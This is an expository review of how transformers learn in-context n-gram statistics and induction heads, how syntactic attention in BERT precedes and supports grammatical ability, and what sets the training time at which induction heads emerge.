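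The final stage involves more than counting pairs. In the example, an induction head that attends only to exact matches gives B a probability of 2/3, not 3/5. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, identified two ways in which the circuit can correct for small counts:

- If every sequence begins with a special start token, the head can give that token as much attention as two matching positions, and the start token can count half for A and half for B. This is the same as adding one to each count.
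- Without a start token, the head can pay a little attention to positions that don't match. In the example, an A followed a B twice. If each of these As gets a sixth as much attention as a match does, the probability of B is 2 / (3 + 2/6), which is again 3/5.

The second method blends unigram counts into the bigram estimate. D'Angelo and colleagues found both patterns in transformers trained on chains with a memory of two tokens. They also built chains in which contexts with the same last token tend to have similar continuations. On these chains, the models used partial matches even when they had a start token, and gave more weight to matches on the most recent token than on the older one. So a model that has moved on to a longer n-gram can still use shorter ones when exact matches are rare.

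### Whether the simpler predictor causes the delay

The unigram predictor might be a useful step towards the bigram predictor, or it might hold the model back. Edelman and colleagues tested this by training on two-token chains drawn from a range of distributions between two extremes. At one extreme, the two rows of the transition matrix are nearly the same, so the current token hardly matters and the unigram predictor is close to the best possible. At the other, a chain at A is about as likely to stay there as a chain at B. Both tokens are then equally common in the long run, and counting them is no better than guessing.

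Edelman and colleagues tested all the models on chains from the original distribution. Those trained without a useful unigram signal learned much faster and had no long plateau, even though the test chains differed from their training chains. The researchers conclude that the unigram solution probably delays learning of the bigram solution.

However, removing the unigram signal from the data also roughly doubled the bigram signal. Let $a$ be the probability of staying at A and $b$ that of staying at B, and let $\lambda=a+b-1$. The chain mostly repeats the same token when $\lambda$ is near 1 and mostly alternates when it is near −1. When $\lambda$ is 0, the current token has no influence on the next. The square of $\lambda$ measures how strongly neighbouring tokens depend on each other. It averages 1/6 if $a$ and $b$ are independent and uniform, as in the original data, and 1/3 if they are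 equal.

A stronger signal could itself speed up learning. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proved that gradient descent on a simplified two-layer transformer learns an induction head from random Markov chains. In the proof, the gradient of the first layer computes a form of mutual information between pairs of tokens, which is largest for tokens that depend on each other directly. For neighbouring tokens in a two-token chain, this equals $\lambda^2$. Varying the token frequencies while holding $\lambda$ fixed would distinguish the two explanations.

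### Why one layer has to wait for the other

Edelman and colleagues also analysed a minimal model that keeps only the essential parts of the two layers. In slightly changed notation, its score for token $i$ after a sequence $x_1,\dots,x_p$ is

$$\text{score}(i)=\sum_{t=1}^{p}\mathbb 1[x_t=i]\;\sum_{d=0}^{t-1}v_d\,W(x_p,\,x_{t-d})$$

Each position $t$ votes for its own token. The numbers $v_d$ stand for the first layer and set how much weight it puts on the token $d$ places back. The matrix $W$ stands for the second layer and compares the current token $x_p$ with what the first layer found. These are the votes after A A B A B A for four settings of the weights:

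| First layer looks at | Second layer rewards | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the position itself | every pair equally | 4 | 2 |
| one token back | every pair equally | 3 | 2 |
| all distances equally | identical tokens only | 10 | 5 |
| one token back | identical tokens only | 1 | 2 |

The first row is the in-context unigram predictor, and the last is the in-context bigram predictor. Each middle row has only one half of the induction circuit, and its votes still favour A, much as the unigram counts do. A model gains little from either half without the other, which is a natural cause of a plateau.

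Edelman and colleagues calculated the first two steps of gradient descent and showed how training gets started anyway. They used two-token chains and a simpler loss than cross-entropy, with all the $v_d$ equal at the start and all the entries of $W$ equal. In the first step, the entries of $W$ that match a token with itself grow about four times as much as the others, which moves the second layer towards the right solution. But the first layer's weights grow most at $d=0$ and less with increasing distance, with no special increase at one token back. The weight $v_1$ becomes the largest only in the second step, when $W$ already favours identical tokens.

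If $W$ changes slowly, the model spends some time with an almost uniform second layer and a first layer that favours the current position, which is the unigram predictor in the first row of the table. When the chains carry no unigram signal, the first step doesn't push the first layer as strongly towards $d=0$, which fits the shorter plateau in the experiment.

The calculation also predicts that, after the second step, the first layer favours looking back by any odd number of tokens, though only looking one token back is useful in the end. This is easiest to see in chains with $a=b$. Suppose the model finds earlier copies of the current token and gives more weight to the tokens that came $d$ places after them. The dependence between tokens $d$ places apart is $\lambda^d$, and the dependence between the current token and the next is $\lambda$, so the average benefit is proportional to $\lambda^{d+1}$.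 Looking two tokens back helps in chains that mostly repeat and hurts in chains that mostly alternate, and these effects cancel over all chains. Looking one or three tokens back helps in both kinds of chain. With $\lambda$ uniform between −1 and 1, the average of $\lambda^{d+1}$ is 1/3 for one token back, 0 for two, 1/5 for three and 0 for four.

Edelman and colleagues found the same alternating pattern at short distances in their transformers, shortly before the second drop in the loss. In the two-token task, it was visible after 64,000 training sequences. Because the pattern has no use of its own, its appearance in both models is good evidence that the minimal model captures part of what happens in the transformer.

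The minimal model captures the plateau less well. During training, it spent far less time at the unigram predictor than the transformers did, if any. The evidence that the second layer learns first is also weaker in the transformers, partly because the second layer's attention pattern depends on the first layer's output. The pattern could still look wrong when the second layer's weights are almost fully learned.

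### Corpus bigrams and copying in the same data

Unlike these chains, a language model's training data makes both kinds of statistic useful. The artificial data of Bietti and colleagues is closer to real training data in this respect, because it combines a fixed table of Shakespeare bigrams with trigger characters whose outputs change from sequence to sequence.

To see which part of the model learns what, Bietti and colleagues simplified a two-layer transformer. They froze the embeddings and several other matrices at random values. Four matrices remained to be trained: one for each layer's attention, an output matrix that turns what the second layer retrieves into a prediction, and a feed-forward matrix for the corpus bigrams. They treated each one as an associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors $u_i$ and $v_j$ as a sum:

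$$M=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,v_ju_i^\top$$

Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so multiplying $M$ by $u_i$ returns roughly the vectors stored with $u_i$. The researchers could therefore check at any point in training how many of the necessary pairs a matrix had stored.

The model learned the corpus bigrams first. The loss on ordinary characters fell quickly, and the predictions of the feed-forward matrix soon came close to the Shakespeare bigram table. Accuracy on the triggers took longer to improve. Language models show the same order, but in this setting the researchers know exactly which predictions depend on which statistics.

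One reason transformers learn corpus bigrams before copying is that bigrams require only one matrix, while copying requires three that work together. With fixed embeddings, learning the bigram matrix by itself is a convex problem, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a worse solution.

Bietti and colleagues then studied the copying circuit alone. They removed the feed-forward matrix, trained only on the triggers' outputs, and froze different matrices for the first 300 steps. Training the two attention matrices achieved nothing until the output matrix had learned its pairs. The output matrix could learn them even while attention was still spread evenly over the whole sequence, because after a trigger's first appearance its correct output is always somewhere in the earlier text, while other characters may not be. The right pairs therefore stand out on average, although the matrix's predictions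 were poor at this stage. Learning was then easier when the second layer's attention was learned before the first layer's. In a simplified setting, they proved that three gradient steps in this order are enough to build the circuit.

The first layer also learned to attend to the previous token much faster at early positions than at late ones. Bietti and colleagues think this is because the circuit needs only one earlier appearance of each trigger, and the first appearance usually comes early in the sequence.

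Later in training, the induction head and the learned corpus bigrams interacted. When the triggers were the same in every sequence, the induction head became active only for them. When the triggers varied, it became active for every repeated character, so copying competed with the corpus bigrams. The model usually copied, unless the copied character was also one of the top predictions in the corpus table. This is sensible because a common pair is weak evidence that its first character is a trigger. Around the same time, the feed-forward and output matrices drifted slightly away from the pairs they had stored.

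These experiments show that the model learns corpus bigrams first, but they don't show that learning bigrams delays copying. Bigrams and copying depend partly on different matrices here, whereas in the minimal model of Edelman and colleagues, the unigram solution affects the same first-layer weights that the induction circuit needs.

### Simpler predictors as near-stationary points

Gradient descent moves slowly wherever the gradient is small. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, showed that the gradient nearly vanishes at weights that implement a shorter n-gram predictor than the data require. They write the gradient of the loss as an average over chains and sequences:

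$$\nabla L(\theta)=\mathbb E\,\Big\langle\, p_\theta(x)-p(\cdot\mid x),\ \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\Big\rangle$$

The first factor is the error in the model's prediction for sequence $x$. The second describes how the log-probabilities respond to small changes in the weights $\theta$.

Suppose the next token depends on the previous two, but the model implements the in-context bigram predictor. Its error then depends on the token before the current one. For example, it might overestimate the probability of B after A A and underestimate it after B A. At this point in weight space, however, the model's response to small weight changes depends only on the current token and the chain, so the two errors are weighted equally and cancel when averaged over sequences.

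The model's prediction can't depend on the older token because the head that should fetch it outputs zero, and the second layer also gives zero weight to that head's output. A small change to either the output or the weight has no effect while the other is still zero.

Varre and colleagues proved this for a simplified two-layer transformer in which the first layer's attention depends only on position. The gradient approaches zero as the sequence length and attention weights go to infinity. At finite values a small gradient remains, which is why the term is "near-stationary". Their result holds for any n-gram length and vocabulary size, whereas the step-by-step calculation by Edelman and colleagues covers bigrams with a two-token vocabulary.

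The theory predicts that the loss will plateau at that of a shorter n-gram predictor, and that some head's attention will change when the model leaves the plateau. Varre and colleagues saw both. On chains with a memory of three tokens, the plateaus matched the losses of the shorter predictors. On chains with a memory of two, both first-layer heads at first spread their attention evenly. On the next plateau, both attended to the previous token. Then one switched to the token two places back, and the loss fell again.

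A near-stationary point explains why training would slow down there, but not why training reaches that point, how long it stays or how it leaves. The theory also doesn't fully determine the order in which models learn the predictors. Under certain assumptions, a predictor that uses only the token two places back is also near-stationary, and in randomly drawn chains that token is no less informative than the previous one. Yet the models used the previous token first.

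### Three quantities that grow in turn

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, calculated how long training should stall on a related task. Their model receives $N$ pairs of an item and a label, followed by one of the items again, and must output that item's label. This takes the same circuit as copying the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The first layer connects each label with the item before it, and the second finds the label whose item matches the last one.

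They assumed that all the weights start at zero, that every step uses the gradient over the entire data distribution, and that the data look the same after any rotation of the vectors. Under these assumptions, they proved that training can change only 19 independent quantities, however many weights the model has. Each quantity is the strength of one possible connection. In experiments, three of them became large:

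- $\gamma$, the strength with which the model outputs what the second layer retrieves
- $\beta$, the strength with which the second layer looks for a matching item
- $\alpha$, the strength with which the first layer attends from a label to its item

When the researchers trained these three alone and held the other 16 at zero, the loss curve was nearly the same, and the circuit even formed slightly earlier. So in this task, the induction circuit doesn't need any other mechanism to form first.

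For the three-quantity model, Muşat and colleagues proved that the quantities always grow in the order $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\alpha$. Before the attention layers have learned anything, the second layer returns an average of everything in the context. Outputting this average helps because it includes the right label, but the benefit shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. Once $\gamma$ has grown, attending to the right label improves the output, but the second layer can find that label only through the faint trace of each item that an untrained first layer passes on. The gradient of $\beta$ therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/N^2$. After $\gamma$ and $\beta$ have both grown, the first layer gets a strong signal and $\alpha$ grows quickly.

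The total time therefore grows with the square of $N$, so doubling the number of pairs makes it about four times as long. Experiments with the three-quantity model matched this. Here the stall is the period after $\gamma$ has grown, when the model outputs an average of its context, which is close to what an in-context unigram predictor does.

The proof of the timing also assumes that all the vectors are perpendicular to one another and that the model always has to label the item from the last pair. Real networks start from random weights rather than zero, and a head that happens to attend slightly to the previous token could shorten the delay before learning.

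In both this proof and the work of Bietti and colleagues, the layers learn in order from last to first. A different setup can reverse that order. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer transformer with a feed-forward layer in between learns Markov chains with longer memory in three phases. The feed-forward layer first selects which earlier tokens matter, then each first-layer head settles on one of them, and the second attention layer sharpens last. Varre and colleagues point out that the proof assumes the model is trained in separate stages and the heads start at different positions, which removes the plateaus.

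### A jump in the amount of data

In *Phase Transitions in Attention* (June 2026), Lavie, Fischer and colleagues presented a theory of the previous-token head alone, which they call a copy head. They asked which attention pattern a Bayesian learner would prefer after seeing a given number of training sequences. Their model has one attention layer and is trained on random sequences, with the correct answers supplied, to output the previous token at every position.

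Each attention pattern has a penalty with two parts, as in the free-energy formula of singular learning theory. One part measures how badly the pattern fits the data, and it grows with the number of sequences. The other measures how improbable the pattern is before any data arrive. With softmax attention, spreading attention evenly has the lowest penalty at the outset, because it needs no differences between the attention scores. Attending to the previous token requires large differences but fits the data far better.

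With few sequences, spreading attention evenly has a lower total penalty than the copy pattern. The penalties become equal at around 300 sequences in Lavie and colleagues' experiments, and beyond that point the copy pattern has the lower one. Patterns in between have a higher penalty than either, so the preferred pattern jumps from one to the other, which physicists call a first-order phase transition. When they trained networks with Adam, a standard optimiser, the loss dropped abruptly close to the predicted point. Lavie and colleagues also predict that the number of sequences needed grows slightly faster than the sequence length $L$, roughly as $L\ln^2L$.

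The jump depends on the softmax. With linear attention, which omits the softmax, the network smoothly began to spread its attention over the whole sequence, then gradually shifted it towards the previous token. Lavie and colleagues link these two patterns to the unigram and bigram stages described by Edelman and colleagues, because a layer with even attention can only measure how often each token occurs.

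The theory assumes a very wide network and long sequences, and its model has no second layer that could use the copy head. More importantly for the plateaus, the transition it describes occurs as the amount of data increases, not as training continues. Lavie and colleagues trained networks on datasets of different sizes and compared the final results. Edelman and colleagues used new sequences at every step, so their models saw more data as training went on, but a network partway through such a run need not resemble one that has finished training on the same number of sequences. The theory explains why attention can change abruptly better than it explains how long the plateau before that change lasts.

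### What carries over to language models

The transformers of Edelman and colleagues count unigrams and bigrams in the sequence they are reading, while a language model's first unigram and bigram predictions come from corpus statistics stored in its weights. The corpus statistics in the Markov-chain data are close to uniform, so the nearest counterpart to the stages in which a language model learns corpus statistics is the first stage of these experiments, when the small transformers give every token equal probability.

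Language models might still learn to count single tokens in context before they learn to count pairs. Belrose and colleagues found that Pythia-12B benefited from context on artificial unigram text earlier in training than on bigram text. This fits that order but doesn't show that the model was counting.

The evidence that a simple solution delays a better one concerns two in-context predictors that share the same attention weights. A language model can learn corpus bigrams with little use of attention, so the evidence doesn't apply directly to language models. Testing whether strategies compete inside a language model requires separate experiments, such as those on grammar in BERT.

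The order in which the layers learn also looks different. In the two-layer language model of Hoogland and colleagues, previous-token heads were visible before induction heads, while in most of the Markov-chain work the second layer learns first. Part of the difference may come from the measurements, since a second-layer head can't show an induction pattern until the first layer passes on the previous token. The early rise in K-composition in the language model suggests that its second layer had begun to adapt by then. The data may matter too. In real text, a previous-token head helps predict trigrams even without an induction head, so training can favor it early, whereas in the artificial tasks it is useful only as part of the induction circuit.

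A stall of the same kind would also be hard to see in a language model's average loss, which can keep falling as the model improves at thousands of other predictions, even if the induction circuit makes no visible progress. A transformer trained on Markov chains has nothing else to learn until the two halves of its circuit work together, so the stall shows in its loss.

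## Syntactic attention and grammar in BERT

BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, can be used to test whether strategies compete inside a language model. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT from scratch and found that its attention heads start to track grammatical relations shortly before the model gets better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. As with induction heads, an internal structure appears before an ability that seems to depend on it, but here the researchers intervened on the structure while the model was learning. They repeated the training with an extra term in the loss that suppressed or encouraged these attention patterns.

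### Measuring syntax in attention and in predictions

BERT is a masked language model. Researchers hide about 15% of the tokens in each text, and BERT predicts them from the tokens on both sides, rather than predicting the next token. Its heads can therefore attend forwards as well as backwards.

Linguists often describe a sentence by its dependency relations. Each word except the main one depends on another word, called its parent. In "the bird builds ugly nests", "ugly" depends on "nests" as a modifier, and "nests" depends on "builds" as its object. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in one type of relation, such as that between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

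To measure it, they treat each head $h$ as a crude parser. Its guess for the parent of word $i$ is the word that shares the strongest attention with $i$ in either direction:

$$f_h(i)=\arg\max_{j\neq i}\;\max\left(a^h_{i,j},\,a^h_{j,i}\right)$$

For each type of relation $R$, they select the head $h_R$ whose guesses are most often right. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the share of parents that the selected heads find:

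$$\text{UAS}=\frac{\sum_R\sum_{(i,j)\in R}\mathbb 1\left[f_{h_R}(i)=j\right]}{\sum_R |R|}$$

The test text came from the *Wall Street Journal*. The score doesn't subtract what a head could achieve through position alone. Many words are next to their parents, so a head that always attends to the neighbouring word would find some of them.

BLiMP, the grammar test, contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". To score a sentence, the researchers hide each token in turn and add up the log-probabilities that BERT gives to the hidden tokens:

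$$\text{score}(x)=\sum_i \log p\left(x_i\mid \text{all the other tokens}\right)$$

The model is right if the grammatical sentence has the higher score, so guessing gives 50%.

### The attention changes first

Chen and colleagues trained three models with different seeds on Wikipedia and a collection of books. Each step covered 256 texts of 512 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens. In all three runs, the loss dropped steeply between roughly steps 20,000 and 30,000. UAS jumped at the start of this drop and levelled off almost at once, while the loss kept falling. BLiMP accuracy turned upwards later in the drop.

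The researchers call these two moments the structure onset and the capabilities onset. They date each one by the sharpest upward bend in a curve $f$:

$$\text{break}(f,\Delta)=\arg\max_t\,\Big(\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]\Big)$$

Even a smooth curve has a sharpest bend, so the formula can identify when a change happens but not whether it is abrupt. The evidence that it is abrupt is the shape of the curves. Five public BERT runs from the MultiBERTs project also show an early jump in UAS, but their checkpoints are too far apart to confirm the order.

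The drop involves more than grammar. At the structure onset, the models' scores also rose on most tasks in GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, measured after brief extra training on each task. Their scores on some categories of BLiMP fell at that point.

The model's complexity changed direction between the two onsets. Chen and colleagues measured this complexity by estimating how many dimensions BERT's internal vectors occupy, using the distances from each vector to its two nearest neighbours. If the vectors fill $d$ dimensions evenly, the ratio of the farther distance to the nearer one exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-d}$. The ratio exceeds 2 half the time in one dimension, but only about 0.1% of the time in ten.

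The estimated dimension fell for most of training, most steeply just before the structure onset. It rose between the onsets, then fell again. A measure based on the size of the loss gradient also rose sharply between the onsets. The researchers interpret this interval as a phase in which the model rapidly memorises information, but that interpretation depends on the choice of measure, since the size of the weights grew throughout training. The local learning coefficient in the two-layer model of Hoogland and colleagues also fell and then rose around the formation of induction heads. However, that coefficient describes the weights, while the estimated dimension describes the internal vectors, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

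### Suppressing or promoting the structure

An earlier change need not cause a later one. To test whether grammar depends on the attention patterns, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{masked}}+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\in D(i)}\gamma(i,j),\qquad \gamma(i,j)=\max_h a^h_{i,j}+\max_h a^h_{j,i}$$

Here $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend on word $i$, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention in any head from a word to its dependent plus the strongest in any head from the dependent back to the word. A positive $\lambda$ penalises this attention and a negative one rewards it. An automatic parser supplied the dependency relations for the training text.

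The table gives averages over three seeds. The loss excludes the added term.

| Training | Loss, 100,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP | Loss, 300,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Structure promoted | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Structure suppressed | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

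(The paper equates 100,000 steps with about 13 million tokens, but its batch size implies about 13 billion.)

Suppression lowered BLiMP accuracy from 0.74 to 0.67 and removed any clear structure or capabilities onset. Later results make it less likely that the suppressed models did badly on grammar only because they were worse language models overall. After 300,000 steps, their loss was 1.76, about the same as that of ordinary models at 100,000 steps, but their BLiMP accuracy was 0.62 instead of 0.74.

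The suppressed models still scored above the 50% expected from guessing, and at 300,000 steps they kept roughly half of the ordinary models' margin over chance. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the structure is necessary for grammatical abilities is therefore somewhat too strong. They acknowledge that the model eventually learns other ways to represent some of what it needs.

Grammar did not improve in proportion to the amount of structure. Promoting the structure left BLiMP accuracy at 0.74 after 100,000 steps and made the loss much worse. In the promoted models, BLiMP accuracy began its steep rise before UAS levelled off, so a model may need only a certain amount of the structure to learn grammar.

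The intervention may also affect more than syntax. Syntactically related words are often close together, and the suppressed models attended less to nearby words in general, so some of the damage could come from losing local attention. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that something closely associated with the structure might be responsible, but point out that when they shifted the structure onset, the capabilities onset always followed it. Penalising attention between equally close but unrelated words would help separate the two explanations.

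### A competing strategy

With syntactic attention suppressed, the loss began to fall quickly at around step 6,000, earlier than in ordinary training. For a while, models trained this way had a lower loss than ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues infer that BERT can learn another useful strategy, which syntactic attention normally holds back.

They tested for this strategy by cutting short segments out of texts, hiding one token in each, and measuring the probability the model assigned to the correct token. The suppressed models improved first on the longest segments, then on progressively shorter ones. Next-token models match short n-grams before long ones, but the two results are not directly comparable, because this test measures how well BERT uses a fragment of text, not how closely its predictions match those of an n-gram model. The suppressed models' attention also depended less on the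 distance between tokens. Both findings suggest that the models were using the meaning of words throughout a text and largely ignoring word order, though neither identifies the mechanism.

If the strategies compete, briefly suppressing syntactic attention might give the model the benefits of both. Suppressing it for 3,000 steps made the jump in UAS earlier and larger, and the loss at 100,000 steps was 1.75 instead of 1.77. Longer suppression made the jump later and smaller, and eventually prevented it. Models did worst when suppression ended around step 6,000, while they were learning the alternative strategy.

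Chen and colleagues conclude that a model cannot go through the structure onset after the alternative transition, but they don't establish why. A plausible reason is that once the alternative strategy predicts many of the tokens that syntactic heads would help predict, the gradient toward forming those heads is weaker. In-context unigrams may delay bigrams similarly in Markov-chain experiments. The learning rate may also be a factor. It rose for the first 10,000 steps and then declined, so models released at different times had different learning rates when they could first form the structure.

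The benefit of brief suppression had disappeared by 300,000 steps, when both kinds of model had a loss of 1.55. The small lead at 100,000 steps may also be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the 3,000-step setting for having the lowest test loss at that point. Brief suppression seems to speed up training without producing a better final model, although the two kinds of model continued to differ in their predictions somewhat more than ordinary models with different seeds.

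### Whether the metric creates the jump

A gradual improvement can look sudden if the metric has a threshold. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), made this argument about abilities that seem to appear abruptly as models get larger. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters $N$, and a task counts as solved only if the model gets $m$ tokens in a row right. With constants $c>0$ and $\alpha<0$, and treating the tokens as independent,

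$$p(N)=\exp\!\big(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\big),\qquad \text{accuracy}(N)\approx p(N)^{m}$$

If the probability of getting one token right goes from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the probability of getting all five tokens of an answer right goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. Schaeffer and colleagues found this effect in GPT-3's arithmetic. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump with model size, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading.

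The same objection applies to curves over training time, because both UAS and BLiMP accuracy have thresholds. UAS counts a parent as correct only if the attention head gives that word more attention than any other, and BLiMP accuracy counts a sentence pair as correct only if the grammatical sentence has the higher score. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced UAS with the average attention weight on the correct word, and BLiMP accuracy with the relative probability $p/(p+\bar p)$, where $p$ belongs to the grammatical sentence and $\bar p$ to the other. Both curves still had clear breaks, which also remained when they measured progress by how far the weights had moved instead of by training steps.

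The test on attention is the more convincing of the two. The relative probability can be rewritten as

$$\frac{p}{p+\bar p}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ln p-\ln\bar p)}}$$

This metric is continuous but an S-shaped function of the difference in log-probability, so it can still make a steady change look steep. Plotting the difference itself would avoid this. Neither metric can explain the steep drop in the loss, though, because the loss is already an average of log-probabilities.

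Other researchers have disputed the general argument. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots scores on two sets of exam questions against models' pretraining loss and finds a turning point even with continuous metrics. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), points out that the emergence score used for BIG-Bench can miss real jumps. For example, the emergence score would fall below its threshold if four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%.

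In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied how results vary between random seeds. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. They trained 80 models per setting and tested them on sentences where the two rules give different answers. When 90% of the other training sentences favoured the grammatical rule, most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The results also formed separate clusters when measured by loss, so the split was not caused by using accuracy as the metric. The experiment shows that a model can settle on either rule, with few cases in between, though this result concerns differences between runs rather than sudden changes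 within one run.

### UAS does not predict grammar scores across seeds

Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between UAS and BLiMP accuracy among the 25 finished MultiBERTs models, though one might expect a positive one if syntactic attention supports grammar. UAS did not correlate significantly with the loss either. The $R^2$ values they report, −317 and −2,821, are hard to interpret, since a line fitted to the same data in the usual way can't have a negative $R^2$. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports a similar result for a range of language models, using trained probes instead of attention. How well a probe could recover syntax from a model did not explain the model's scores on grammar tests.

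This is compatible with the suppression experiment if grammar needs only some minimum of syntactic attention. Ordinary training probably took all 25 models past that minimum, after which differences in UAS would matter little. But one still can't use UAS to estimate how good a finished model's grammar is.

### The same order in GPT-2 and Pythia

The sequence also appears in models that predict the next token. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, measured UAS and BLiMP accuracy in Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. UAS jumped at around 512 million tokens, and BLiMP accuracy rose steeply right after. The order was less clear in small GPT-2 models that they trained themselves, because BLiMP accuracy was already rising before UAS jumped, paused during the jump, and then rose again.

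Aoyama and Wilcox also trained two-layer GPT-2 models with a similar penalty on syntactic attention. The penalty brought UAS close to zero by the end of training and lowered BLiMP accuracy. A penalty ten times as strong lowered BLiMP accuracy further. This supports the causal claim in a second architecture, though in very small models.

In Pythia, UAS jumps at roughly step 250, before induction heads form. The models' predictions are still close to corpus bigrams at that point, so some of the rise in UAS may come from heads that have just begun to attend to neighbouring words. Subtracting the score of a head that always attends to the same position relative to the current word would show how much.

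### Syntactic heads in finished models

Even if a model needs syntactic heads while it learns grammar, it may not rely on them later. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads in the smallest GPT-2 model that attend from verbs to their subjects more often than position alone would explain. They gave the model 48 sentence openings such as "The flower by the bed is" and forced these heads to attend only to the wrong noun, "bed".

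The researchers then compared the probabilities of a continuation that suits the subject ("blooming") and one that suits the other noun ("made"). On their scale, 1 means the model treats "flower" as the subject and 0 means it treats "bed" as the subject. The intervention lowered the average from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly favoured the true subject. Random sets of four other heads had a larger effect in 12% of the simulations on this measure, and in only 3.5% on a second measure that used the probabilities of all possible next words.

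Timkey and Linzen suggest that the information is also available elsewhere in the network, or that the heads are left over from an earlier stage of training when they mattered more. They couldn't test the second idea because GPT-2's intermediate checkpoints aren't public. Other syntactic heads seem to influence finished models. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that amplifying the output of three heads in Pythia-1B improved or maintained BLiMP accuracy on sentences such as "what did she buy", where "what" is the object of a later verb.

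### How much data the structure needs

A model that trains longer usually also sees more text, so either could cause an abrupt change during training. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separated the two by training a four-layer BERT repeatedly on fixed datasets of 1,000 to 60,000 texts, each 128 tokens long. They evaluated each run at the checkpoint with the lowest loss on new text. UAS stayed low for small datasets and rose sharply over a narrow range of sizes. On small datasets, the models began to overfit without forming the structure, so more training did not make up for too little data.

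To explain the threshold, Catteau and colleagues analyzed a simplified attention layer that must find one informative token among random ones. In one version, the informative token carries a fixed signal and a second signal that is randomly positive or negative. Heads with identical attention can use the fixed signal, but they can use the second only if they specialise, with one head responding to each sign. In the best solution, the heads stay unspecialised until the amount of data passes a critical value, after which the difference between them grows continuously from zero. In Lavie and colleagues' theory of copy heads, by contrast, attention jumps from one pattern to another.

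When signals differ in strength, the heads learn the strongest first and need more data for each weaker one. This would produce a simple-to-complex order even if training time had no effect. In the BERT experiment, however, the four most common grammatical relations all emerged at about the same dataset size rather than in sequence.

For the first signal, Catteau and colleagues also derived a link between the data and the training time that specialisation requires. In a limiting case,

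$$\frac{\tau}{\ln(\sqrt D/\eta)}\;\to\;\frac1C\;\leftarrow\;\frac{\alpha_c}{\lambda}$$

where $\tau$ is the training time before the heads specialise, when every step uses new data, and $\alpha_c$ is the critical number of training sequences divided by the number of dimensions $D$. The size of the initial weights is $\eta$, and $\lambda$ is here the strength of a penalty on large weights. $C$ measures how sharply the loss curves downwards from its starting point in the direction of the signal. A signal with a larger $C$ therefore needs both less data and less time.

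## What sets the time at which induction heads appear

Papers report that induction heads form after anywhere from 64 million to several billion training tokens, partly because models read very different numbers of tokens per update (training step). *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2026) gives a formula that predicts when they form from the batch size (the number of sequences per update) and the context size (the number of tokens per sequence), both of which researchers choose before training.

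### A formula for the number of updates

Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of web text, using each token once. For the smallest model, which has two layers, they varied the context size from 4 to 2,048 with a batch size of 16, and the batch size from 4 to 512 with a context size of 1,024. They also included six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained with a batch size of 1,024 and a context size of 2,048. No induction heads formed at context sizes of 4, 8 or 16, which left 35 models.

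For each model, they took the highest prefix-matching score of any head and fitted three straight segments to its curve: a flat start, a steep rise and a plateau. The emergence point is where the first segment meets the second. The number of updates before that point is approximately

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $C$ is the context size, and $e^{13.26}$ is about 574,000. With a batch size of 16 and a context size of 1,024, the denominator is 2.79 × 73.5, which gives about 2,800 updates. Each update covers 16,384 tokens, so the heads appear after about 46 million tokens. With Pythia's settings, the formula gives about 390 updates of 2.1 million tokens each, or 0.8 billion tokens. Pythia therefore needs a seventh as many updates but 18 times as many tokens.

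Both exponents lie between 0, which would mean that heads form after a fixed number of updates, and 1, which would mean that they form after a fixed number of tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates needed by 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context size reduces updates by 35% and increases tokens by 30%.

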